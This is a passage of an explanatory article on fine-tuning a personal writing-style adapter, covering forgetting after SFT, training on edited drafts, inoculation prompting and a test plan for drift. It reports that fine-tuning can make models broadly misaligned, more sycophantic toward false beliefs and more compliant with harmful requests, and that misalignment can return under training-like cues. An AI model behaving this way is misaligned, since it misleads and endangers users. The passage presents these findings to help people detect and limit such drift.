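Llama also got worse at ordinary conversation after SFT on arithmetic puzzles. When a judge compared its replies with GPT-4's, its win rate fell from 41.6% to zero, whereas after reinforcement learning it was 42.0%. Perhaps the SFT model had started responding to every message as if it were a puzzle.

Training a model on its own answers limits forgetting only if the answers are reasonably recent. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused a lot of forgetting. In two small models, it caused less forgetting than SFT on the larger model's answers in three of six comparisons and more in the other three. When the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data, it scored similarly or higher on the trained task, with little or no forgetting.

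Comparing good answers with bad ones doesn't seem to protect a model's old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning only from successes preserved those skills about as well as the usual kind, while a method similar to DPO, using pairs of answers from other models, resembled SFT. This is a reason to be cautious about training on edits with DPO, although a person's edits at least start from the model's own drafts.

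### Do edited drafts cause less drift?

The budget email shows why they might. Suppose the model had given each of its own 32 words in the finished email a probability of 0.6 and each of the person's two words a probability of 0.01. The surprise, or SFT loss, is the sum of −ln *p* over all the words, which would be 16.3 + 9.2 = 25.5 nats. If the person had written all 34 words and the model had given each a probability of 0.1, the surprise would be 78.3 nats. SFT reduces surprise by changing the weights, so the fresh email would probably change them more.

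*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers took GPT-4.1 answers that expressed a trait, such as concern for animal welfare, had either GPT-4.1 or a small Qwen model rewrite them, and trained the small Qwen model on the result. Training on its own rewrites hurt the small model's score on a hard science test less than training on GPT-4.1's rewrites did. A larger Qwen model's rewrites hurt the score about as little, while rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 lowered it, so the effect may depend on how similar the rewriting model is to the one being trained.

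But the model also learned the trait less strongly from its own rewrites. If the same happens with edits, someone who wants a large change in style may have to accept more drift.

*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) also supports the idea. Its system trains a model to rewrite expert answers in the target model's usual style, which reduced forgetting. Wang and colleagues likewise found that tiny changes by GPT-4o made human-written training text less disruptive.

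The idea that a person's edited drafts cause less drift is still only a hypothesis, because models made all these rewrites and no experiment compared a person's edits with the same person's fresh writing. The warm replies were also rewrites of a model's text, and training on them still caused drift. If the findings about fresh answers apply to edits, drafts go out of date as the model is trained, so a person should edit new drafts after each round of training instead of reusing old ones.

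### Inoculation prompting

Penalties and mixed-in data limit how much the model changes overall. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to target one unwanted trait. The researchers add an instruction to show the trait to each training prompt, then leave out that instruction when people use the model.

In their simplest example, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the method, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English and often in capitals. They argue that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

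The method also greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, using only the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned to write insecure code. Another dataset contained harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it also made the model somewhat misaligned, and the same instruction reduced the effect. Someone who trains a model on their own unusual tastes might therefore need this kind of protection too.

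For a personal adapter, the instruction should name the trait the person doesn't want. If every training prompt asked for emails without pleasantries, the model might learn to leave them out only when asked. An instruction such as "You are cold and impatient with people" might let it learn brevity without coldness. But the two traits may be too close to separate. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capitals, although this didn't happen in a smaller Qwen model.

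Inoculation doesn't remove the trait completely. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts still produced misaligned answers, including "You write insecure code", which they hadn't used in training. Dubiński and colleagues later found that cues from the training data can bring the misalignment back, which is another reason to test inoculated models with prompts that resemble their training data.

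### A test for one person's adapter

A fair test compares three versions of the same model: the original, a prompt-only version and one with the adapter attached. The prompt-only version should get a well-written style note and about five of the person's emails as examples. The prompt needs as much care as the adapter, since a poor prompt would make any fine-tuning look good. Before the test, the person should write down how much damage they would accept.

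| Test | Material | Signs of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out writing | Notes for the 40 most recent emails, none used in training | Invented or missing facts |
| Other genres | 20 requests for condolences, complaints, stories and explanations | The style of work emails in the wrong place |
| Facts | 300 questions, some with a false belief or an expression of sadness added | More errors, or more agreement with false beliefs |
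| Refusals | 100 harmful requests, and 100 harmless ones that sound risky | More compliance with the first group, or more refusals in the second |
| Opinions | 50 questions about politics, ethics and personal advice, asked ten times each | A larger shift than between two runs of the original model |

All three versions should write the held-out emails from the same notes. The person then picks the draft they would rather send, without knowing which version wrote it. If the person chose between the adapter and the prompt-only version by tossing a coin, one or the other would win at least 27 of 40 comparisons about 4% of the time. A 24 to 16 split would be more common, so it isn't much evidence of a real difference. It would also help to have the person edit some drafts from each version, and to check every name, date and number against the notes.

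Later emails in a thread often quote earlier ones, so each thread should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. If the person writes to different audiences, the test set should include emails to each of them.

The person should compare the two models' answers to each factual question. Suppose the original model is right on 12 questions that the adapter version gets wrong, and wrong on 4 that the adapter version gets right. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the person should ask more questions before concluding anything. They should count errors on the questions with false beliefs separately, because an average over all 300 questions could hide a large increase in sycophancy.

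Half the refusal requests should use the format or tone of the training emails, since Xiao and colleagues found that models became more compliant with requests in the style they had been trained on. Someone other than the adapter's owner should read a sample of the answers to the opinion questions, because the owner may not notice a shift towards their own views. The sample should include replies to a bereavement and to a bad business plan.

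These tests should use the exact version of the model the person intends to run, because compressing a model to fit on a laptop can change its answers slightly, as can merging the adapter into the weights. If the prompt-only version does as well on the held-out emails, the person should keep the style note and delete the adapter. If the adapter does clearly better on the emails but causes damage elsewhere, they can retrain it with general examples mixed in, a lower rank or an inoculation prompt, then repeat the tests with new questions. Reusing the old questions would gradually turn the test into another score to train for, much as happened with Kannike's habit score.
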